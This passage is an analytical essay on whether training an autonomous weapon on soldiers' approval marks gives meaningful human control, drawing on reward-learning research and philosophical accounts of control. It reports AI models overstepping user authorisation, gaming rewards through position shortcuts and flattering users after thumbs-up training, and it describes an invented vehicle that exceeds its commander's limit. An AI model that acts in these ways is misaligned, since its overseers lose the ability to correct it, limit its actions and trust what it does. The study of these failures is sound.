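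Even a recogniser that only gives advice can contribute to a killing. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, which may lead people further down the chain to use force. The paper also describes a gradual transition from carrying out a human decision to making one. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. The target is described less precisely for a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, and less precisely still for an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat.

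On their account, the line depends on how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders, and only expert judgement can settle where it falls. An expert examining the mine could at least start from the acoustic signature that someone chose. For the drone in the lorry case, the nearest equivalent would be the 20,000 marks and the model the contractor fitted to them, neither of which contains a written description of a target.

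## How closely does the trained system match what its trainers meant?

A model can reproduce the forty operators' marks almost perfectly without learning what the operators meant by them. The marks may fit several goals, or the model may learn a goal that works only in training conditions. The operators may have disagreed for reasons missing from the model's inputs, and some of their approvals may have been mistakes. There are no public results on these problems in weapons, so the evidence comes from mathematics and civilian systems.

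### Several goals can fit the same marks

Suppose that in the recordings, lorries with a mounted machine gun were always parked by a road at night, and no other vehicle was. The operators approved 73 per cent of the proposed strikes on these lorries and 27 per cent of the strikes on everything else. What mattered to them was the gun. The contractor fits a reward model with two weights:

score = w1 × (mounted weapon) + w2 × (parked by a road at night) − 1

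Each bracket is 1 if the scene has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In training both are 1 or both are 0, so for the armed lorries the score is always w1 + w2 − 1. The predicted chance of approval is sigmoid(score), as before. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the marks equally well, but they give different results for a lorry that is parked by a road at night and has no gun:

| Weights (w1, w2) | Armed lorry, parked at night | Vehicle with neither feature | Unarmed farm lorry, parked at night |
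|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

With a firing threshold of 70 per cent, the third model kills the farmer and the other two don't. More recordings of the same kind would not help to choose between the three models, because all three would fit them equally well. A test on recordings that the contractor had held back would not help either, if they came from the same collection.

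Something other than the operators' judgement therefore determines which model the army gets. Engineers often add a small penalty on the squares of the weights to keep them from growing too large. Here that penalty would select (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2 instead of 4. In a neural network, the result depends heavily on which feature is easier to detect in the image, and at night a lorry's position beside a road may well be easier to detect than a gun. A modest number of scenes with unarmed lorries parked at night would distinguish between the models, but someone would have to think of including them.

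Reward models do make this mistake in practice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes how models trained on people's comparisons come to rely on features that merely accompany the preferred behaviour, and then fail when those features change. In the paper, having raters give a reason with each choice made the error significantly less common. The lorry record lacks such reasons, which an operator could have supplied by adding "because of the gun" to a few of her marks.

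*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) includes a small test in which a model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. In training, four of the five always came from one category, such as fruit. On other categories the model often did no better than chance, probably because it had learned to pick whatever wasn't a fruit. Adding unlabeled examples from the new category largely fixed the problem. An army might similarly benefit from unlabeled recordings of the region where it plans to use the weapon, but a 100-question test about food is weak evidence for that.

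*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains when the data are unlimited. Human data cannot distinguish two rewards that would produce the same data, but this is harmless if both rewards also lead to the same behaviour. For most kinds of data, they lead to the same best policy as long as the system stays in the environment where it learned. The guarantee fails when the environment changes, even by a fairly small amount.

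Suppose that 90 per cent of the lorries that look a certain way in the training region carry ammunition, and the rest belong to farmers. A sensible reward might give +1 for destroying an ammunition lorry and −9 for destroying a farmer's. The expected value of a strike is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9, or 0. A perverse reward, with −1 for ammunition lorries and +9 for farmers' lorries, also comes to 0, so an operator's choices about whether to strike would look the same under either. In a region where only half of these lorries carry ammunition, the expected value of a strike is −4 under the sensible reward and +4 under the perverse one.

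A contractor is unlikely to end up with a reward this perverse. The theorem shows only that the data don't exclude it, and requires a reward that depends on what happens after an action. Enough comparisons between clips that show the outcome would exclude it, if the raters' mistakes follow the assumed pattern, but the operators in the lorry case saw no outcomes. Skalse and colleagues also suggest collecting data in several environments, since rewards that agree in one may differ in another.

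That remedy doesn't work for a deeper ambiguity, which appears once we stop assuming that people choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person's behaviour into a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into action, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. An operator who approves twelve strikes on parked lorries may want ammunition destroyed and be either good or bad at spotting it. She could even want the opposite of what she appears to want and get every decision wrong.

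Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out that last possibility. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour, and the reversed pair takes hardly any more words to describe. They also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complicated than some absurd ones, such as that the person has no goal and just acts this way. To choose between explanations, engineers need assumptions about what people value or how they make mistakes, and they can't get these from observing behaviour alone.

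Engineers usually assume that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random. This rules out the possibility that an operator wants the opposite of everything they choose, but it works badly when mistakes are systematic. If tired operators often mistake hay bales for ammunition crates, the model learns that lorries carrying hay are worth attacking.

### Goals that fail in new conditions

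A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward. The researchers generated 100,000 different levels so that the program could not rely on memorised routes, but they put the coin at the right-hand end of each one. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The program still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

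Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system's skills carry over to new conditions but its goal does not. In ordinary incompetence, by contrast, a program gets stuck or behaves at random. A drone that couldn't cope with unfamiliar terrain might crash or miss, whereas one that had learned to attack vehicles parked beside roads could find a farm lorry and hit it accurately. The second drone would be performing well by most measures.

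The other experiments in the paper show how hard it is to guess which goal a program has learned. In one maze, the researchers rewarded a program for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The colour and shape had always appeared together in training, so the reward had never favoured one over the other. In another maze, a program earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the program went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

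They also changed CoinRun so that the character could walk through the wall at the end of the level. The character reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. But the part of the program that estimated future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. It had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chose the character's actions. A ministry that inspected only a weapon's scoring model could similarly misjudge what the weapon's policy would do.

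The researchers set out to produce these failures, so the experiments don't show how often they would happen by accident. Later work has found them in other settings, though. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested maze programs on levels where the true goal and a likely substitute called for different behavior, and scored the programs on both. When their score on the true goal fell, the programs still did well on the substitute, which nobody had used in training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models learned to choose that position, and the effect spread to questions unlike those in training. Further training on unbiased questions reversed it, but unevenly. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a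 related fault in language-model agents, which learn to call a tool in response to cues unrelated to whether they need it.

The general reason for these results is that if two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the reward does not favour the intended one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this, showing that a capable system trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. The commander in the lorry case took the weapon to a region where none of its trainers had marked a scene, which is where a difference between the intended goal and the learned one would show up.

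### Disagreement that the model cannot see

The forty operators may have marked similar scenes differently because they knew different things or read the instructions differently. For example, one might refuse a strike because she recognises a village on market day. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's inputs.

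They prove that standard training on comparisons then ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. It therefore reflects how often an option wins, but not how much each win or loss matters to the person choosing. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid scheme for low-income students. The minority who need the grants care a great deal about this information, but the chatbot learns to leave it out.

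In the lorry case, suppose 32 of the operators think that a strike on a certain type of parked vehicle is slightly better than holding fire, and put its value at +1. The other eight come from farming districts, recognise the vehicle and put the value at −9. The average is −1, which favours holding fire. But a model trained on their comparisons predicts that an operator will prefer the strike 80 per cent of the time.

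A 90 per cent threshold would still prevent that strike. But the model would also predict 80 per cent approval if all forty operators were unsure and each approved such strikes four times out of five. An army might reasonably treat the two cases differently, since in the first it could ask the eight who did not approve what they had recognised.

Accounting for strength of feeling isn't always an improvement. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous, and in a brigade those might be the people keenest to fire. When the disagreement is just noise, spread evenly over the options, the standard method ranks the options in the same order as the average would. In general, though, no method can recover the average from comparisons alone, however many it has.

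Pooling also gives raters a reason to misreport. An operator who thinks her colleagues approve strikes too readily could refuse strikes she considers lawful, to make the model more cautious. Her marks would then not record what she would do herself, which is a problem if anyone later treats them as her judgement. We can't tell from the statistics whether pooling also reduces her share of the blame, because that is a moral question.

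The paper's proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree or that the inputs leave something out. The researchers tested this on a set of chatbot comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A model trained on the mixture, without labels showing which instruction each rater had followed, scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to elicit one. A version that predicted a range and judged each answer by the low end did so on 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

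This is a useful gain, but the method needs comparisons, and the record in the lorry case contains none. The method also measures only disagreement in the data, not the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. A farm lorry unlike anything in the recordings could therefore get a narrow range and a high score.

### Approvals that were mistakes

Even a model that perfectly matches the operators' approvals repeats their errors. Suppose a first version of the weapon's software proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 100 are wrong. The operators approve all 900 correct proposals but catch only 30 of the wrong ones, so 70 of their 970 approvals are errors. If the contractor uses the approvals as positive examples in the next round of training, 7.2 per cent of those examples will train the model to propose wrong strikes.

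This is still better than the original 10 per cent. If the operators again caught a random 30 per cent of the errors in the next round, the proportion would fall to about 5 per cent. But they are unlikely to miss errors at random. Retraining tends to remove the mistakes that operators can recognise and keep the ones that look right to them, such as a farm lorry that resembles a supply lorry on a night-time recording. If the second version repeats only those mistakes, the operators will approve everything it proposes, and their approval rate will rise from 97 to 100 per cent even though about one strike in fourteen is wrong.

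Automation bias makes this worse. People working with a machine that is usually right tend to accept its suggestions without checking them properly, and here nine out of ten proposals are correct. As the software improves, operators have less reason to look closely, so an approval becomes weaker evidence that anyone judged the scene. The figure of 30 is invented, and the true figure for a given group of operators might be far higher or lower. An army could measure it by mixing in proposals it knew were wrong.

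Commercial developers have run into a version of this problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favoured answers that agreed with the user. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

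OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. The company began to withdraw the update within days.

The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem. An army would repeat the mistake if it trained a weapon on operators' approvals and then accepted the weapon because operators approved of what it did. The army would also be less likely to notice the weapon's errors afterwards. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI could watch how they responded. After a night strike, an army may record a destroyed farm lorry as a supply lorry,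 which would hide the error.

### How much do testing and better data help?

A defender of preference-trained weapons can accept all of this and reply that engineers know how to reduce the problem. There is good evidence for that. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the program became much more likely to go for the coin wherever it was. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and found that the program could then cope with coins anywhere. For the lorry case, this suggests that a few hundred well-chosen scenes among the 20,000 might be enough.

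The amount of variety needed differs from task to task, however. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner. The researchers varied the cheese's position over a larger and larger area around that corner, and the program kept relying on location until the area was quite large. More importantly, the researchers knew which coincidence to break because they had created it. A contractor would have to suspect that all the armed lorries were parked at night before it could look for exceptions. The 100,000 levels already varied in almost every other respect, and that had not helped.

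Other methods try to find the gaps automatically. The minimax-regret approach concentrates training on situations where the program falls furthest short of the best possible score. That suits a game, where the computer knows the true score. An army would need people to score the new situations, and their scores may be flawed. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program learned to collect the coin correctly by continuing to train in the altered levels, without any information about reward. A weapon that did this would change its behaviour after the ministry had accepted it.

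Estimates of uncertainty could help the weapon hold fire when it has no good basis for a decision. The contractor could train several models and block any strike on which they disagree. If it got all three sets of weights in the table above, their predictions for the unarmed lorry would range from 0.27 to 0.73, which is a clear warning. But models trained on the same data often learn the same shortcut, so they could agree and still be wrong. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misplaced goals when they repeated their training from different random starting points.

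Testing catches some failures before release. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A test can catch a fault only if it includes the kind of situation in which the fault appears. The ministry in the lorry case would have needed to test the weapon on enough unarmed vehicles parked at night to establish that errors were rare, preferably in the region where the commander meant to use it.

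The strongest part of the reply is that human soldiers misapply their training too. A soldier who has learned in one region that pickups with covered loads are hostile may fire on a farmer in another. Unlike models, soldiers also get tired and frightened. A contractor can run a scene through a model a thousand times, with small changes, to see what affects its decision, and can correct every copy after finding a fault. But until then every copy has the fault, whereas forty soldiers are unlikely to share one misunderstanding.

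No public study seems to have tested soldiers and a weapon of this kind on the same scenes, so nobody can say which would make more mistakes, but they would probably make different kinds. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people can't deduce one another's goals from behaviour alone either, and that they work them out by sharing assumptions about what others are likely to want. A recruit who sees only armed lorries parked at night already knows that the gun is what matters. If she didn't, her instructor could tell her in one sentence instead of finding several hundred recordings of harmless lorries.

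## Does shaping a weapon through training count as controlling it?

A driving instructor shapes how her pupils drive, but she doesn't control their cars ten years later. The forty operators shaped the weapon that destroyed the farm lorry. Whether they or anyone else controlled it depends on what control requires, and the main accounts of control lead to different answers.

### Tracking and tracing

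In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wanted to give policy-makers and designers a detailed theory of meaningful human control, which Horowitz and Scharre (2015) and Roff and Moyes (2016) had already noticed was missing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the view of Fischer and Ravizza, two philosophers of free will, that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps her indoors while a neighbour needs help sees the reason to go out but can't act on it. Someone who acts under brainwashing responds to reasons that aren't their own.

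Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people carry out through machines, which gives two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software or machinery lie between the person and the effect. It must also respond to the relevant facts.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold its effects against them.

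The second condition gets its name from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink knowing she would drive.

### The case for counting training as control

An army that trains a weapon on approvals hopes the model will learn judgements nobody can write down as a rule. Civilian research offers modest evidence that this is possible, since Ziebart and colleagues' model predicted taxi drivers' routes better than the rule "take the fastest way" did. If control means that a weapon responds to people's reasons, a trained weapon could be under more control than one that follows a rule.

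The delay between training a weapon and using it does not by itself rule out counting training as control. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish *prior control*, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from *real-time control*, and they count choosing a system's training examples as prior control. They suggest that if all the values in a machine's moral model come from people, we might call its decisions "(indirectly) human-controlled". They add that no other kind of control may be feasible for very capable machines in complex settings.

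Prior control also leaves people time to think. If a supervisor watches twenty weapons and each proposes a strike every five minutes, she has 15 seconds for each proposal. An operator who spends fifty hours on her 500 recorded scenes has six minutes for each. Supervision is also tiring. Van Diggelen's team put eight soldiers through a simulated search mission with robots, and several said that control mattered to them but shouldn't mean approving many of the robots' actions.

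A trained weapon can also react after people have lost the chance to. Devitt imagines a child walking into a building when a missile is already on its way. With an ordinary missile, the child dies and we call it a terrible accident. A missile that could abort, or work out which corner of the building to hit to do the least harm, might do what the person who launched it would have wanted. Devitt thinks machines may come to weigh some of these questions faster and more comprehensively than people.

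This argument defeats the view that control always requires someone to watch the weapon, but it assumes that the weapon responds to the operators' reasons.

### Reasons and their stand-ins

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven test for tracking by asking what the weapon would do if the facts were different, an idea they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The weapon should strike if the lorry is carrying enemy supplies and hold fire if it isn't, even when everything else looks the same. They give the example of a program that failed this test because it told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, and so would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that has learned to attack vehicles parked by roads at night fails in the same way.

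Tracking doesn't require the weapon to understand anything. The weapon only has to behave differently when the reasons differ, so it can track reasons even if machines can't have them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system based on probabilities can track reasons reliably enough.

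But they do require the match to be demonstrable, which is harder in the lorry case than it looks. Even if the contractor was lucky and the model learned exactly what the operators cared about, the weapon still fails the condition if nobody has tested it on cases that would reveal a mismatch. The test need not be large. If the ministry showed the model 300 harmless parked lorries, chosen at random from the commander's region, and it fired at none of them, the ministry could be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such lorries was below 1 per cent.

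Elsewhere in their chapter, Van Diggelen and colleagues set a stricter test for meaningful control, under which machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made but may not make any themselves. When operators mark a recorded scene, they decide what to do about that scene. When the weapon meets a lorry that nobody marked, it has to extend their decisions to a new case, and it's hard to see how that is merely carrying them out. The chapter doesn't fully reconcile this test with its remark about indirect control, and the two conflict when a weapon is trained on human judgement.

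### Whose reasons?

The tracking condition requires only that the reasons a system follows be human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may be under control even if it doesn't always follow the person who deploys it, as long as it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of someone else along the chain, such as a designer or a legislator. For instance, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws rather than its owner's private interpretation of them.

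This helps the defender of training, because the forty operators can be the people whose reasons count. But suppose the operators' brigade worked under a night curfew, so any vehicle moving supplies after dark was suspect. The commander's region has no curfew, and farmers there bring in the harvest at night. The weapon tracks the operators' reasons perfectly, but not the commander's. One can say the operators are in control, but they don't know the operation is taking place. If the relevant reasons are those of the person who has to judge this attack, the weapon is tracking the wrong people's reasons.

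The operators may not have a common set of reasons either. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, point out that organisations can take decisions that none of their members directly supports, because of the procedure they use to combine opinions. The same could happen in training. Imagine that an army asks three operators to answer three separate questions about a lorry, and that all three answers must be yes before a strike is acceptable:

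| | Is it carrying military supplies? | Is the area clear of civilians? | Is it better to strike now than to wait? | Would she strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operator 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Operator 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

If the contractor trains a model on the majority answer to each question, the model will approve a strike that every operator would refuse. Recording operators' reasons can help, but a contractor who pools the reasons separately can produce a weapon that tracks no actual person's reasons.

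### Judgements made months before

A defender might reply that a trained policy applies the operators' judgements to the present scene instead of repeating old answers. The policy is something like a long list of conditions, and the scene determines which of them apply. If a lorry drives off before the strike, the weapon can respond to that.

I think this is right about changes in the facts, as long as the sensors can pick them up and the training scenes included something similar. It doesn't hold for changes in people's reasons. Suppose the two sides agree a local truce that protects all traffic until dawn. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system's behaviour to change when the relevant reasons change, but the truce changes nothing that the weapon's sensors can detect on the road. A written rule has the same weakness, but an engineer can add a line to it in minutes. To teach the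 model about truces, the contractor would need new marks and new tests.

The commander can still respond to the truce by leaving the weapon switched off or choosing another road. This is real control, but it comes from the commander's authority over the mission, not from the training. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that the earlier people decide, the longer they can deliberate but the less they know about the situation. They recommend settling as much as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. Crews can let Goalkeeper, a naval gun that shoots down missiles, fire by itself because they use that mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where situations are much more alike than on supply roads at night.

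Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful human control, and together they cover a weapon's whole life. Before an attack, operators need training and information, and engineers must test the system until it behaves predictably. During the attack, someone must have the means and the time to intervene. An accountability framework must apply from the first design to the weapon's retirement. The ratings that operators give during training can contribute to predictable behaviour, and the record of who gave them may help a later inquiry, but they don't give anyone a way to intervene during an attack.

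Scholars disagree about whether someone must be able to intervene just before an attack. Asaro, a long-standing critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must make a decision close in time to each attack. Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's principle but doubt that today's procedures are good enough. A late decision gives little control if the person only pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on, an example Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote from Horowitz and Scharre.

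### Who understands the weapon and answers for it?

Tracing fails most clearly when the people who understand a weapon aren't the ones who command its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, since they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Although nobody intends any misuse, the tracing condition isn't met, because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

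The lorry case fits this description closely. The contractor's engineers know that the model's training data included nothing from the commander's region. The commander knows who will have to explain a strike, but has heard that experienced soldiers trained the weapon and may trust it more because of this. The operators know how they judged their 500 scenes, but this gives them neither knowledge of the weapon nor authority over it. The person most likely to meet the condition is an official at the ministry who read the test results, signed the acceptance and expected to answer for it.

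The commander might also meet this condition, because the definition requires only that a person be *in a position* to understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw a comparison with a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system. The pilot ought to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him act as he should in an emergency. If he skips the check, responsibility for a crash traces back to that omission. If he checks properly, it may trace back to the designers, who have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult. A contractor could meet that duty by letting the commander's staff run local recordings through the model before the mission.

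But an army can ask only so much of a commander. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in this setting, whether staff could shut it down immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. An army could make someone accountable for all of this without giving them the means to check it. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn about the *moral crumple zone*, in which a person takes the blame for a badly designed system they never had a real chance to control.

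### Four properties a designer can check

Tracking and tracing don't tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore derive four properties from them:

1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, a description of the situations in which it can work and also ought to, and it stays inside them.
2. The people and the machine have compatible representations of the task, the setting and each other's limits.
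3. The people have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
4. Explicit links connect what the machine does to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The *forward link* is a person's awareness of it when deciding, and the *backward link* lets an investigator get from an outcome to the decisions behind it.

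All four come in degrees. A system may have them all and still not be fully under control, but one that completely lacks even one of them is not under control.

Training on approvals helps most with the second property, since it's a way of giving the machine a representation of what people want. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that inferring preferences from behaviour probably isn't enough, because people don't plan as rationally as the methods assume. Training also does nothing for the other half of the property, the commander's representation of the machine.

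The other three properties require things that are missing or wrong in the lorry case. Nobody wrote down that the weapon should stay in regions like the one where the operators worked. The commander had authority to activate it but little ability to judge it. An operator marking her four-hundredth recording may have thought of it as data entry, in which case there is no forward link. The backward link leads from the strike to a model and then to 20,000 marks, without singling out any decision as the one that mattered. The fourth property is the most demanding, and the paper acknowledges that it goes further than the original tracing condition.

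### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose looking for *control gaps* instead of asking who is responsible. An agent has causal control over what it brings about. It has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap exists when an agent exercises causal control without the moral control that it should "possess or emulate". They argue that there are no responsibility gaps, and that the danger lies in releasing such agents. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

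On this account, the gap opened when the commander activated the weapon, and it would have existed even if no lorry had come along. People then have a duty to reduce the risk to a morally acceptable level. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do this: making the machine a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, safety engineering, and social control.

The word "emulate" matters for preference training because one can describe such training as an attempt to make a weapon behave as if it had the operators' moral control. How well it succeeds is then an empirical question, and a good test record would be evidence of success even if nobody could explain the model. This makes the proposal more practical than tracking and tracing, but someone still has to decide what counts as "morally acceptable". If one ministry tolerates one wrongful strike in a hundred and another tolerates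 only one in ten thousand, they will disagree about whether the same weapon has a responsibility gap.

### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues would replace "control" with "command". They argue that control, meaning direct oversight with the capacity to intervene, defeats the purpose of an autonomous system because it slows decisions and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Armies already use another model, *mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed. Devitt introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different mechanism, in which a commander gives instructions in advance. Hepworth and colleagues' 2026 version treats the machine as a subordinate that acts within the commander's intent.

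In their invented example, a commander has to send a wounded soldier to hospital on an unmanned vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses the partly covered one and orders the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports it, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the news arrives.

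This answers one objection to preference-trained weapons, because the reasons that govern the mission are the commander's own. The commander in the lorry case could have ordered the weapon to spare anything that looked agricultural, if it could process such an order. Hepworth and colleagues also come very close to claiming that training a weapon counts as controlling it. They say their approach aims to shape the machine's constraints and preferences to match the ethical and legal considerations that guide the commander, rather than to predict everything the machine does.

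The example is much less reassuring if the vehicle is armed. The machine went past a limit when it couldn't reach its commander, which Hepworth and colleagues count as good initiative. It lost a few minutes, and the commander could approve the decision afterwards. A weapon that went past a limit on targets might kill someone, which later approval couldn't undo. Mission command also relies on mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't have this, so the commander can only have confidence in it based on testing. They mention a supply vehicle that keeps following the same sergeant because its reward function gives too much weight to familiar data. The soldiers might mistake this for affection, and a commander could just as easily mistake a weapon's learned habit for an understanding of the order.

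They also reject the idea of an accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. That's true of the lorry, but tracing also requires that some person in the chain understood what the weapon might do.

### Where the verdicts differ

The accounts come apart more clearly if we vary the case. In one variant, the commander knows that the weapon attacks harmless parked lorries and uses it anyway. In another, thorough tests in the new region show that it almost never attacks civilian vehicles, and the commander has read the results, but nobody can explain how it tells them apart. Some interpretation is involved, but the verdicts seem to be these:

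| Account | Original case | Reckless commander | Reliable weapon nobody can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Not under control | Under control | Probably under control |
| Four properties (Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues) | Not under control | Not under control unless the missing properties are added | Better, but the backward link is still missing |
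| Control gap (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks) | Gap | Gap, because the weapon is as dangerous as before | No gap if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Meaningful human command (Hepworth and colleagues) | Doubtful, as nobody had tested the weapon for this mission | Under command | Under command within the tested limits |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the result in the second column, though it may look odd. In their view, control determines whose act it was but doesn't make the act right. They conclude that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law is carrying out a deliberate unlawful attack and is plainly to blame for it.

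The last column matters more for policy because it describes the weapon an army would want to buy. That weapon could be acceptable under three of the four accounts, in each case because of the tests and what the commander knew about them. The operators' marks are the same in all three columns.

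## What have governments said about control exercised before use?

Governments in the CCW broadly agree that people must exercise judgement over the use of autonomous weapons, but they disagree about when. If people can exercise all of that judgement before the weapon is switched on, soldiers who mark training scenes might supply part of the control that the law requires. Their marks cannot be enough if someone must also be able to respond to events during the operation.

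### Early positions on learning

The treaty's 2016 Review Conference set up the GGE to build on earlier meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, two of which bear on training. One is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, which states should consider across a weapon's whole life cycle. The other is that people and machines can interact in various ways and at various stages of the life cycle, as long as the interaction ensures that the weapon's use complies with the law. A defender of the lorry drone can point out that marking 20,000 scenes is an interaction at an early stage, but the principle doesn't settle whether early interaction is enough on its own.

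Two other early papers dealt with learning more directly. In 2018, China listed "evolution" among the defining features of a lethal autonomous weapon, by which it meant that the device learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond what people expected. In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

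These criteria lead to different conclusions in the lorry case. The contractor finished training the drone before the army used it, so it never evolved in China's sense. It could still fail the ICRC's criterion, which applies regardless of when the learning took place, simply because nobody knew how the model would treat parked lorries in a region missing from its training data.

In 2023, the treaty's members asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the content of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft in 2024, known as the rolling text, and revised it as the talks went on. Even the definition of an autonomous weapon remained in dispute for a long time. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes a week of talks in September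 2025 in which the chair rewrote that part of the text, and delegates then spent part of the last day on further wording from the ICRC.

### What the December 2025 text covered

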